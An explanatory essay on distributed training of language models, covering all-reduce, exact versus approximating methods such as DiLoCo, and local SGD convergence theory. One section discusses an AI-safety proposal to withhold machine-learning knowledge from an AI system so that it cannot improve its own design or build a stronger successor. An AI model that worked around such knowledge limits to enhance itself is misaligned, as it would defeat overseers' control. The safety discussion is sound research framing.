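# Training algorithms that reduce communication, and whether they make distributed training part of machine-learning research

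## How one model is trained on many chips, and what is being asked

Distributed training means training a single machine-learning model on many chips at once. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained this way, on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging data throughout the run. This exchange takes time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of a step with four seconds of computing and one second of synchronization, so a fifth of the total time is lost. Researchers have responded with algorithms that communicate less. Many of these change the computation itself, so they produce a different model from the one ordinary training would have produced, and someone has to test whether it is as good.

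Designing such an algorithm requires knowledge of processors and networks, some mathematics, and experience of how neural networks learn. The amount of each matters for one idea in AI safety, which is to give an AI system a thorough knowledge of computing but none of machine learning.

### What a training step does

A language model consists of a fixed series of calculations and a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how bad those predictions were, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.

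Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a sample of the training text, computes the gradient on it, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\, g_t$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\gamma$ for the learning rate, a number the designer picks. The sample used for each update is called the batch, and batches are large. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.2 million tokens, or about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

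Few people train language models with plain SGD. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum of gradients in which older ones count less, so the weights keep moving in directions that are consistent across successive batches. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives each weight a step size adjusted to its own past gradients, and it also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Such rules for updating the weights are called optimizers. Researchers judge the trained model by its held-out loss, which is its loss on text kept out of training, because a model can lower its loss on familiar text partly by memorizing it.

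A single chip is too slow to train a large model and has too little memory. Avesani and colleagues measured 105,000 tokens per second when they trained GPT-2, a model of roughly 128 million weights, on one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor (GPU). If speed falls in proportion to size, a model ten times larger would need more than three years on that chip to train on a trillion tokens. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, counts 16 bytes of memory per weight in a typical set-up: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for the two averages that Adam-type optimizers store. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, while a common data-centre GPU has 80. So it usually takes a group of chips to hold one copy of the model, and many such groups to finish training in a reasonable time. A group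 that holds and trains one full copy is called a worker.

### One step on four workers

The standard way to use several workers is data-parallel training. In the GPT-2 example, the model is small enough for each worker to be a single GPU, and four workers share a batch of 512 text sequences of 1,024 tokens each. All four start the step with identical weights. Each runs the model forward on 128 of the sequences to get the loss, then works backward through the calculation to get the gradient. The L40S has room for only 32 sequences at a time, so each worker processes its share in four parts and adds up the gradients. Each worker ends up with a gradient of 128 million numbers, about 256 megabytes, and the four gradients differ because they come from different text.

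The workers then average their gradients using an all-reduce, an operation in which each participant contributes a list of equal length and receives the sum of all the lists. They could send their whole gradients to one another, but each would then send 768 megabytes. Passing pieces of the gradients around a ring reduces this amount. Suppose the workers are A, B, C and D, and each divides its gradient into four chunks of 64 megabytes. In the first round, A sends its chunk 1 to B, B sends its chunk 2 to C, C sends its chunk 3 to D, and D sends its chunk 4 to A. Each receiver adds the incoming chunk to its own version, then passes the partial sum on in the next round. After three rounds, D holds the complete sum for chunk 1, A for chunk 2, B for chunk 3 and C for chunk 4. Three more rounds carry these sums around the ring so that every worker has all four. Each worker has then sent six chunks,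 or 384 megabytes. It divides the sum by four and applies the optimizer. Since all four workers started from the same weights and apply the same rule to the same average, they begin the next step with the same weights.

The time for this exchange depends on two properties of the network that are easy to confuse. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay that every message suffers however short it is. With $N$ workers, a gradient of $M$ bytes, a bandwidth of $\beta$ bytes per second and a delay of $\alpha$ seconds per round, the ring takes roughly

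$$T \approx 2(N-1)\,\alpha + \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\cdot\frac{M}{\beta}$$

A faster link shortens the transfer but not the delays, which add up as the ring grows. A ring of 1,024 workers needs 2,046 rounds. Avesani and colleagues describe the usual remedy for short messages, arranging the workers in a tree. A balanced tree needs about $2\log_2 N$ rounds, or 20 for 1,024 workers, but the links near its root can become a bottleneck when the messages are large.

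### Methods that leave the update unchanged

The ring works the same way whatever the numbers represent, so an engineer could build it, speed it up or replace it with a tree without knowing that the lists are gradients. The engineer could also check whether it still works by comparing numbers. An exact method is a way of distributing training that leaves the computed update the same, apart from rounding.

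Software for data-parallel training aims at this property by design. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PyTorch Distributed*, described the data-parallel module of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, and made "mathematical equivalence" to training on one machine a requirement. The reason it holds is elementary. If each of $N$ workers averages the gradients of its own $b$ samples, then the average of those averages is the average over all $Nb$ samples:

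$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j\in \text{shard } k}\nabla \ell_j\Big)=\frac{1}{Nb}\sum_{j}\nabla \ell_j$$

Mehta extends the argument by induction over steps. If the workers begin with the same weights and optimizer state, finish each step together, and always update with the full-batch average, they follow the same sequence of weights as a single device would. The proof also helps identify the likely bugs: a worker whose samples go missing, a sample processed by two workers, division by the local batch size instead of the global one, and an outdated copy of the weights. The same criterion applies to methods that divide the model itself, whether they spread the stored weights and optimizer state over the chips, split the matrix multiplications inside a layer, or give successive layers to different chips.

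Mehta proposes three checks. The first runs the same batch on one device and on $N$, and requires the gradients to agree to within one part in 100,000. The second compares checksums across devices after each exchange. The third trains for 100 steps both ways from the same random seed, and requires the final losses to differ by less than 0.0001. Mehta reports no runs that test these thresholds, and they cannot suit every number format. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, rounds with a relative error of up to about 0.004, so the gradient test would probably reject correct programs that compute in it. The general approach works in practice, though. *AoiZora* (2026), which presents a planner for splitting video-generation models over chips, compares 20 training steps under its own layouts with 20 under the official ones. In all 12 settings, the relative difference between the two series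 of losses is at most 0.00025, well inside the rounding error of BF16.

Computers add in finite precision, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing, but 4 + 4 = 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Different chips and different numbers of workers add in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed even this discrepancy by fixing the order of every sum and every piece of training text in a run on 48 GPUs in six machines. Anyone can replay a chosen step of that run on one ordinary device and match it bit for bit. Ordinary optimized training ran about five times as fast on the same six machines.

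Such a replay is strict, but it confirms only that the run followed its recipe. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model in an 8-bit integer format, partly because their reproducible arithmetic ran faster that way. Comparing bits could not have predicted how that choice would affect the model's loss, so they also trained the same architecture on the same data in BF16. After 400 billion tokens, the two losses differed by about 0.2.

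### Methods that change it

An approximating method changes the update itself to reduce communication. It can do this in three ways, which many algorithms combine. The workers can communicate less often, training separately for many steps between exchanges. They can send fewer bits, by rounding the numbers coarsely or leaving most of them out. Or they can stop waiting for one another, so a slow or broken worker doesn't hold up the rest, and its contribution arrives late or not at all.

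A short calculation shows where exactness goes. Suppose the four workers each take one plain SGD step on their own gradient $g_k$ and then average their weights. The average is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}(\theta-\gamma g_k)=\theta-\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_k g_k$$

which is precisely the data-parallel update. Let them take two steps before they average, and the equality fails, because each worker computes its second gradient at its own new weights, a point that a single-device run would never have visited. With AdamW it fails at the first step already, since each worker rescales its gradient by its own running averages before any averaging across workers takes place.

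Li and colleagues considered averaging weights in this way for PyTorch but decided against it. They warned that the results can differ vastly from those of local training and sometimes hurt accuracy, especially when the optimizer relies on past gradients, as momentum does. Five years later, Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google (2025) reached a more favourable verdict on a related method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). In DiLoCo, workers train separately for, say, 30 steps, and the algorithm then feeds their averaged change in weights into a second optimizer. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* compares it with data-parallel training at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. With eight workers, DiLoCo's held-out loss was 3.9 percent worse at the smallest size and 1.1 percent worse at the largest. With two workers,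 it was 0.7 percent worse at the smallest and 0.1 percent better at the largest. These figures came from training each model repeatedly over grids of learning rates and batch sizes. Nobody could have worked out from the algorithm's definition how large the differences would be, or even which method would have the lower loss.

Charles and colleagues distinguish DiLoCo from schemes that send fewer bits because, they say, only DiLoCo "fundamentally alters training dynamics". The difference seems to be one of degree, since coarse rounding also alters the update. Whether that alteration is harmless is again an empirical question.

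The engineer's test therefore no longer applies. Weights from an approximating run will differ from those of a single-device run even when the program is free of bugs, and the size of the difference does not show whether the model is worse. The trained model itself has to be evaluated. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) does this for a Google DeepMind system that exchanges rarely and does not wait. It reports an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1 percent, against 64.4 for data-parallel training, and treats the two as equal. They may well be, but judging whether 0.3 points is more than chance requires knowing how much such scores vary between otherwise identical runs, and measuring that variation also requires training models.

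### Three kinds of knowledge, and the question

The decisions in a distributed run require three kinds of knowledge. Systems engineering concerns processors, links and software, including how long an all-reduce takes, how to hide it behind computation, and how to recover when a chip fails. Engineers test this knowledge by timing runs and comparing outputs. Optimization theory consists of theorems about procedures such as SGD. For instance, it can establish that small enough steps bring the gradient close to zero on any sufficiently smooth function, whether or not a neural network is involved. Empirical machine learning is what researchers know only from training models and observing the results. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) repeats a typical finding, that DiLoCo reaches a lower held-out loss than with other pairings when each worker uses AdamW and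 the second optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, a variant of ordinary momentum. Theory offers limited help with that choice. As Charles and colleagues note, the averaged change in weights that the second optimizer receives is in general not the gradient of any function, so theorems about gradients do not automatically apply to it.

Even exact methods can raise questions that systems engineering alone can't answer. If the GPT-2 batch of 512 sequences is spread over 512 workers, each receives one sequence. Avesani and colleagues measured a GPU processing 65,000 tokens per second with one sequence, compared with 105,000 with 32 sequences at once. An engineer will therefore want a bigger batch, which the all-reduce will average just as exactly. But checking the all-reduce can't show whether the model learns as much per token from fewer, larger steps, because that depends on how batch size affects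 training.

This sorting matters because some people in AI safety have proposed limiting what an AI system knows. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives reasons for caution about designs that rely on models of humans, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) discusses a "STEM AI" confined to technical subjects. A related idea is to withhold knowledge of machine learning, so that the system cannot work out how to improve its own design or build a stronger successor. A comment on Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page about AI that does not modify itself, describes the long-standing worry behind this idea, a future in which AI systems are extremely good at helping people build capable AI and much less good at helping them control it.

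Anyone building such a restricted system would have to decide which parts of the computing literature to keep, and distributed training would be among the hard cases. Its textbooks cover networks, parallel programs and recovery from failure, which a system that knows computing should understand, and many programs outside machine learning also use the all-reduce. But if a competent design also depends on findings that come only from training models, a system without those findings must either leave the decisions that need them to people or run the training experiments itself, which would be machine-learning research.

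## Working out whether communication is the bottleneck

The designer of a distributed run starts by comparing how long a worker takes to compute a step with how long the workers take to exchange the resulting gradients. If the exchange takes much less time than the computation, ordinary data-parallel training is enough.

### A worked example

Take a model with 10 billion weights and two workers in different data centres. In 16-bit numbers, its gradient fills 160 gigabits. With only two workers, a ring all-reduce requires each to send exactly one gradient's worth of data. Let $t$ be the computing time per step, $M$ the size of the gradient in bits, $\beta$ the bandwidth between the workers, and $H$ the number of steps between exchanges. If the workers stop computing while they communicate, the share of time they spend computing is

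$$U=\frac{H\,t}{H\,t+M/\beta}$$

Setting $U$ to one half gives $\beta = M/(Ht)$. With a step of 0.8 seconds and an exchange after every step, the workers need 160/0.8 = 200 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). If they exchange only every 50 steps, as in DiLoCo, they have 40 seconds to send the same data, so 4 Gbit/s is enough.

The formula ignores latency, which hardly matters here. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 10,000 kilometres of fibre, so the two rounds of an intercontinental exchange add about 0.1 seconds, while sending the data over a 10 Gbit/s link takes 16 seconds.

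For the same model and step time, Charles and colleagues report simulated requirements of 104.8 and 3.0 Gbit/s. The first is about half the hand-calculated figure because the simulation overlaps communication with computation. Their simulator, from *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), treats each layer's forward pass, backward pass and gradient exchange as separate tasks. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the last layer's gradient can travel while the chips still work on earlier layers. When workers compute half the time, a step lasts 1.6 seconds, and the link can be busy for nearly all of it. Sending 160 Gbit in that time requires 100 Gbit/s. The published values are spaced about 21 percent apart, and 104.8 is the first above 100.

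Overlap lowers the second figure much less, from 4 to about 3.9 Gbit/s, because with 50 steps between exchanges, only the computing right next to an exchange can hide any of it. Some other detail of the simulation must account for the rest of the discrepancy. The two papers also differ from each other. For this model with an exchange every 100 steps, Charles and colleagues give 1.4 Gbit/s and Douillard and colleagues give 1.7, while the formula gives 2. These estimates are precise enough to choose between a 4 Gbit/s link and a 200 Gbit/s one.

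Charles and colleagues also simulated two much larger models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the bandwidth needed, in Gbit/s, for the workers to spend 50 or 95 percent of their time computing. The simulator includes only the links between sites, on the assumption that those inside each site are fast enough.

| Model | Gradient (Gbit) | Computing time per step | Every step, 50% | Every 50 steps, 50% | Every step, 95% | Every 50 steps, 95% |
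|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights | 160 | 0.8 s | 104.8 | 3.0 | 222.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 6,480 | 26 s | 126.5 | 3.6 | 323.8 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 10,736 | 20 s | 323.8 | 7.5 | 686.6 | 126.5 |

Llama 3's gradient is 40 times as large as the smallest model's, but it needs only about a fifth more bandwidth at 50 percent because each step also takes over 30 times as long. DeepSeek-V3 needs more bandwidth because it is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through a small part of its network. This makes each step quick to compute for a model of its size, but the workers still have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion weights.

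The 95 percent columns matter more in practice, because few organizations would accept leaving their chips idle half the time. At 95 percent, exchanging every 50 steps cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of about five, compared with 35 or more at 50 percent. The reduction is smaller because workers must wait while an infrequent exchange sends everything in one burst, whereas an exchange at every step can overlap with computation.

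### What exact methods can do first

Overlap needs no new hardware and does not change the update. It lets the 10-billion-weight model reach 95 percent at 222 Gbit/s, instead of the 3,800 Gbit/s the formula gives without overlap.

Engineers can also fit the all-reduce to the network. Suppose eight workers are split evenly between two sites connected by a slow link. In a plain ring, 1.75 gradients' worth of data crosses that link in each direction, and the link delays each of the 14 rounds. In a hierarchical all-reduce, the workers at each site first add up their gradients locally, so that each holds a different quarter of the site's sum. Each worker then swaps its quarter with a counterpart at the other site and adds the two, and the workers share the results locally. Only one gradient's worth of data crosses the link in each direction, in a single round.

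Meta uses a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network spanning several buildings, where a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. Meta keeps each worker, a group of thousands of GPUs, inside one building. GPUs in matching positions in different workers exchange their parts of the gradient across buildings. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes using programmable chips in the network to sum the updates and send the result to every site. Each worker would then send its update once, whereas in a large ring it sends nearly twice that amount of data.

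The exact methods that divide the model among chips are used mainly to fit it in memory, but they also determine which data crosses which link. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a course at Argonne National Laboratory, gives memory figures for a model with a billion weights, which takes 16 gigabytes on every GPU if nothing is divided. Dividing the optimizer state among $N$ GPUs reduces this to $8+8/N$ gigabytes on each, dividing the gradients as well reduces it to $4+12/N$, and dividing everything, known as full sharding, reduces it to $16/N$. With full sharding, the GPUs must gather each layer's weights before using them, once on the way forward and once on the way back. This makes two gathering passes and one summing pass, compared with one of each in a ring all-reduce, so full sharding needs about 1.5 times the traffic.

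Tensor parallelism splits matrix multiplications across chips, which have to combine their partial results in every layer before they can continue. In an example from *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), eight chips each send 470 megabytes per all-reduce, and each needs 235 gigabytes per second (1,880 Gbit/s) to finish in two milliseconds. This confines the method to the fast links inside a server or rack. In pipeline parallelism, chips hold successive layers and pass on only the results at the boundaries between them, so slower links are enough, but engineers must feed the batch through in small pieces and schedule the pieces carefully to keep every chip busy.

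In 2026 the open project Marin relied on expert parallelism to train a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights on 768 GPUs. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes the layout. Each layer has 384 small networks, the experts, and sends each token to eight of them. Under full sharding, every GPU would have to gather the whole layer, about 22 gigabytes of weights. Under expert parallelism, each GPU keeps its own experts and sends tokens to the GPUs that hold the experts they need. With 65,536 tokens on each GPU and 3,072 16-bit numbers per token, a GPU sends about 3.2 gigabytes per layer and gets a similar amount back. Sending it takes about 4 milliseconds inside a rack, where a GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second, and would take 64 milliseconds between racks, where it can send only 50 gigabytes per second.

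The gradient exchange between racks is then comparatively easy. If each rack of 64 GPUs holds one copy of the model, each GPU holds about 17 gigabytes of gradient and must send 31 gigabytes in a ring of 12 racks, which takes 0.6 seconds. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives a batch of 46.1 million tokens, a total of 18 trillion tokens, and a plan of about 80 days, or roughly 18 seconds per step. The exchange would therefore take about 3 percent of the time even if it did not overlap with computation, so exchanging gradients less often could save almost no time. The GPUs achieved only 21.5 percent of their theoretical arithmetic speed on the model's own calculations, but less frequent exchange would not have recovered much of the rest.

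Marin's run was not strictly exact, because the software gave each expert a fixed capacity and dropped the 3.4 percent of token-to-expert assignments that did not fit. The team later switched to an exchange that allows messages of uneven size. The network also influenced the model's design. The team halved the traffic to the experts by compressing each token from 6,144 numbers to 3,072 before sending it. An engineer can calculate this saving in advance but has to train the compressed model to find out whether it learns as well.

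Careful placement of data can also help a lot on slower networks. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a European consortium sped up training of a model with nearly a trillion weights from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU. It used 384 GPUs on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany where each GPU has about 25 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other machines. One of the changes involved Muon, an optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. When a matrix is split across chips, they have to gather the pieces before an update, and the consortium removed most of this traffic by placing the data better. Faster communication software also helps. PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius made training of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs 32 percent faster by replacing the library that sends tokens to experts.

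### Buying the bandwidth

An organization with enough money can also buy the links it lacks. Llama 3 reaches 95 percent between two sites at 324 Gbit/s, which is less than the 400 Gbit/s that each GPU in Marin's cluster has to other racks. Suppliers already sell much faster links over moderate distances. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one cluster. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, which supplies the service's storage, puts the link at 136 terabits per second with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light in fibre. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's entire gradient would cross in 0.08 seconds, compared with 20 seconds of computing.

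More such links are likely, because power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of over 100,000 chips beyond single sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, according to *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, which argues that distributed training should stay as close as possible to synchronous SGD.

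A company that can get such links has strong reasons to avoid approximating methods. With an exact method, it can rely on existing findings about learning rates and batch sizes, and it can detect bugs by comparing runs. An approximating method saves money on links, but the company has to spend some of the savings on training runs to tune the method and check the resulting model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which presents an approximating method, reports that data-parallel training across regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower than its own system. But the test used only the minimum bandwidth allocation, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison is "somewhat contrived" because a large project would secure bandwidth in advance.

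The case weakens when someone else owns the hardware. *Agora* (2026), which concerns training over the internet, lists what centralized training assumes: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines that the operator owns. Volunteers' machines meet none of these conditions, and nobody will lay fibre to each of them. Douillard and colleagues estimate that training a model with a billion weights on 25 billion tokens takes 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, they estimate 109 hours for data-parallel training and 0.88 hours for their own low-communication method. A company that wants to use spare chips in distant regions for a week or two has a similar problem, because it would need to arrange network capacity before knowing where the chips will be.

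Mixed hardware causes delays that a faster link can't fix. If one worker takes 1.2 seconds per step and the others take 0.8, the others wait a third of the time. The designer can give the slow worker a smaller part of the batch and weight the average to match. The result is still exact, but this approach works only while the worker's speed stays predictable. More bandwidth also wouldn't do much about failures. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, with ten minutes of recovery after each.

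### The knowledge behind the estimate

Working out whether communication is the bottleneck is mostly systems engineering. Avesani and colleagues calculate training traffic from a model's dimensions and its layout across the chips, and they present the method as a tutorial on networks. Engineers can check the resulting programs with ordinary software tests. Whenever Foreman's team merges changes from the main version of its training library, it runs 50 deterministic steps and requires the loss, gradient size and peak memory use to match the earlier version exactly. The team did this 46 times in seven weeks.

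The same arithmetic suggests how often sites should communicate. In Charles and colleagues' timing model, traffic between sites takes at most half of all communication time once $H$, the number of steps between exchanges, is at least the ratio of bandwidth within a site to bandwidth between sites. With 400 Gbit/s within a site and 10 Gbit/s between sites, that ratio is 40, so the sites would exchange every 40 steps. The calculation doesn't show how training separately for 40 steps affects the model.

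Whether communication is the bottleneck also depends on the batch size. A bigger batch takes longer to process, while the gradient stays the same size. With four times the batch on the same chips, the 10-billion-weight model would compute for 3.2 seconds between exchanges, so communication at 50 Gbit/s would take the same share of each step as it does at 200 Gbit/s with the original batch. How the model learns limits the useful batch size, so systems engineering alone can't determine it. Up to the critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps a model needs. Beyond it, the gain shrinks and training can become unstable.

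Foreman warns that supercomputer users reach this limit early, because large allocations push them towards jobs of about 2,000 machines. Following the common rule of raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size made one 80-billion-weight model break down at step 7 instead of step 29. Foreman advises choosing the batch size first and using the remaining chips for tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism. To find the critical batch size for a new model, researchers have to train it, or smaller versions of it, at several batch sizes.

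## Averaging models less often: local SGD and its convergence theory

When the link between sites is too slow for an exchange at every step, each worker can train its own copy of the model for $H$ steps before the workers average their copies. This method is called local SGD if the workers use plain SGD. Theorists have analysed it for more than a decade, so it is a good test of how much mathematics can help in choosing $H$.

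### The algorithm and its history

Each round of local SGD begins with the same weights $\theta$ on all $N$ workers. Every worker takes $H$ ordinary SGD steps on its own data, and an all-reduce then averages the resulting weights:

$$\theta_k^{(0)}=\theta,\qquad \theta_k^{(h+1)}=\theta_k^{(h)}-\gamma\,g_k^{(h)},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\theta_k^{(H)}$$

Here $g_k^{(h)}$ is the gradient worker $k$ computes at its own current weights. All workers start the next round from the average. Each exchange carries as much data as an exchange of gradients. With $H=1$, the method is the same as data-parallel SGD.

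The idea is older than large neural networks. Mangasarian and Solodov's 1993 paper, *Backpropagation Convergence Via Deterministic Nonmonotone Perturbed Minimization*, described a parallel algorithm in which each processor goes through its own training examples one or more times, and then all processors average their weights. They proved that the gradient of the total error tends to zero if the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The theorem doesn't show how fast the error falls, or whether ten processors are faster than one.

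The method became widely known as a way to train models on mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting the data. In each round, a random sample of phones train on their own data, and a server averages the resulting models, giving more weight to phones with more data. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronized SGD.

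In *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, Stich (2018) proved that, for a class of simple loss functions, $N$ workers can learn $N$ times as fast as one even if they average their models only occasionally. The workers' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which complicates both the proof and the use of the method.

### How drift changes the answer

This divergence is called drift. A model with a single weight $x$ can show its effect. Suppose worker 1's data give the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and worker 2's data give $3(x-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1 and has three times the curvature. The average of the two losses is lowest at 0.75, nearer to 1 because worker 2's loss rises faster away from its minimum.

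Both workers take exact gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step takes worker 1 a tenth of the way to 0 and worker 2 three tenths of the way to 1. If they start at 0.75 and average after one step, worker 1 is at 0.675, worker 2 is at 0.825, and the average is 0.75 again. If they take ten steps before averaging, worker 1 gets to 0.26 and worker 2 to 0.99, and the average is 0.63, so the round has moved the model away from the correct answer. Further rounds bring it down to about 0.60, where it stays. If both workers converge before averaging, they reach 0 and 1, and the average is 0.50.

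*The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues, 2024) gives a general formula for this resting point on quadratic losses. In the example, it is the average of the workers' own minima, weighted by the fraction of the distance to its minimum that each worker covers in a round. After $H$ steps these fractions are $1-0.9^H$ and $1-0.7^H$. With one step per round they are 0.1 and 0.3, in the same ratio as the curvatures, and the resting point is 0.75. With many steps both fractions are close to 1, so the two minima get nearly equal weight regardless of the curvatures.

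The same formula shows the effect of a smaller learning rate:

| Steps between averages | Resting point, learning rate 0.1 | Resting point, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Until each worker converges | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Shrinking the learning rate towards zero, as Mangasarian and Solodov required, therefore eventually removes the error, but it gives up most of the benefit of local steps. With ten local steps at a learning rate of 0.01, each exchange closes 18 percent of the remaining gap to the resting point, compared with 20 percent when averaging after every step at a rate of 0.1.

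The error in the example disappears if the two losses have the same curvature or the same minimum. For linear regression, Patel and colleagues attribute differences in curvature to workers seeing different kinds of inputs, and differences in minima to the relation between inputs and correct answers varying from worker to worker. An organization that holds all its data in one place can avoid both problems by shuffling the data before dividing it up.

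Shuffling does not remove drift completely, because each step still uses a random batch. Glasgow, Yuan and Ma (2021), in *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective*, show this with a loss equal to $x^2$ to the right of zero and $x^2/10$ to the left. They started at the minimum, took 1,024 noisy steps, and repeated the experiment 65,536 times. Averaged over these runs, the position moved steadily to the left. Noise pushes the weight equally hard in both directions, but the weight returns quickly from the steep side and slowly from the shallow one. Adding workers doesn't remove this bias, because they all drift the same way on average. In the worst case the bias grows in proportion to $\gamma^2H^{3/2}$, and it is zero only when the workers average after every step.

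### Convergence bounds and the choice of interval

Most of the theory assumes that the loss is convex and smooth. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so it has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. Smoothness with constant $L$ means that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Stich also required a minimum amount of curvature everywhere, and concluded that $H$ can grow as large as the order of

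$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{Nb}}$$

without slowing learning in the long run, where $T$ is the number of steps each worker takes and $b$ is its batch size. The proof follows the average of the workers' weights at every step, although the workers never compute it between exchanges. This average moves almost as it would in data-parallel SGD, with a discrepancy that depends on how far apart the workers are.

Stich bounded the squared distance between workers by a quantity that grows as $H^2$. For workers with the same data distribution, Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2020), in *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, improved this to $H$, since independent random errors partly cancel, as in a random walk. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, give a bound in which the effect of drift is easy to see. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting weights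 to the minimum, $R$ the number of rounds, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in one worker's gradient. For a small enough learning rate, and up to constant factors, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at most

$$\frac{D^2}{\gamma HR}+\frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{N}+L\gamma^2\sigma^2H$$

The first term reflects the distance to the minimum, and falls as the workers take more or larger steps. The second is gradient noise, which averaging over $N$ workers reduces. The third is drift, which does not depend on $N$. The best learning rate balances these terms, so a designer who changes the interval $H$ also has to reconsider the learning rate. If drift is the main obstacle and the total number of steps is fixed, the learning rate should halve when $H$ becomes eight times as long.

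When the workers' data differ, the guarantees get worse. Patel and colleagues proved that, whatever the step sizes, there is a convex problem on which local SGD's expected excess loss is at least of the order of

$$\frac{LD^2}{R}+\frac{(L\sigma^2D^4)^{1/3}}{H^{1/3}R^{2/3}}+\frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{NHR}}+\frac{(L\zeta^2D^4)^{1/3}}{R^{2/3}}$$

$\zeta$ measures how strongly the workers disagree at the joint minimum. In the one-weight example, their gradients at 0.75 are 0.75 and −0.75, so $\zeta$ is 0.75. An upper bound of the same form already existed, so nobody can prove a better general guarantee from these assumptions alone. The table shows how each term changes when $H$ is eight times as large and the total number of steps, $HR$, stays the same.

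| Term | Source | Effect of an interval eight times as long |
|---|---|---|
| $LD^2/R$ | Too few exchanges | 8 times as large |
| $(L\sigma^2D^4)^{1/3}/(H^{1/3}R^{2/3})$ | Drift from gradient noise | 2 times as large |
| $\sigma D/\sqrt{NHR}$ | Limited data | No change |
| $(L\zeta^2D^4)^{1/3}/R^{2/3}$ | Drift from differences in data | 4 times as large |

The first term does not contain $H$, so extra local work can't make up for missing exchanges. Patel and colleagues explain this with two workers and two weights, where each worker's data depend on only one of the weights. However long it trains, each worker corrects its own weight and leaves the other unchanged, so averaging their models can at best halve the remaining error in each weight. Doubling the averaged change would solve this problem in one round, but Patel and colleagues construct others where no such multiplier removes the $LD^2/R$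 term.

For a given number of exchanges, more local steps reduce the noise drift in the second term, but halving it takes eight times as many steps. A larger batch on each worker also helps by lowering $\sigma$. The third term depends only on the total number of gradients computed, and it applies to every method that learns from the same number of samples. The fourth term is a reason to shuffle the data wherever privacy and bandwidth allow.

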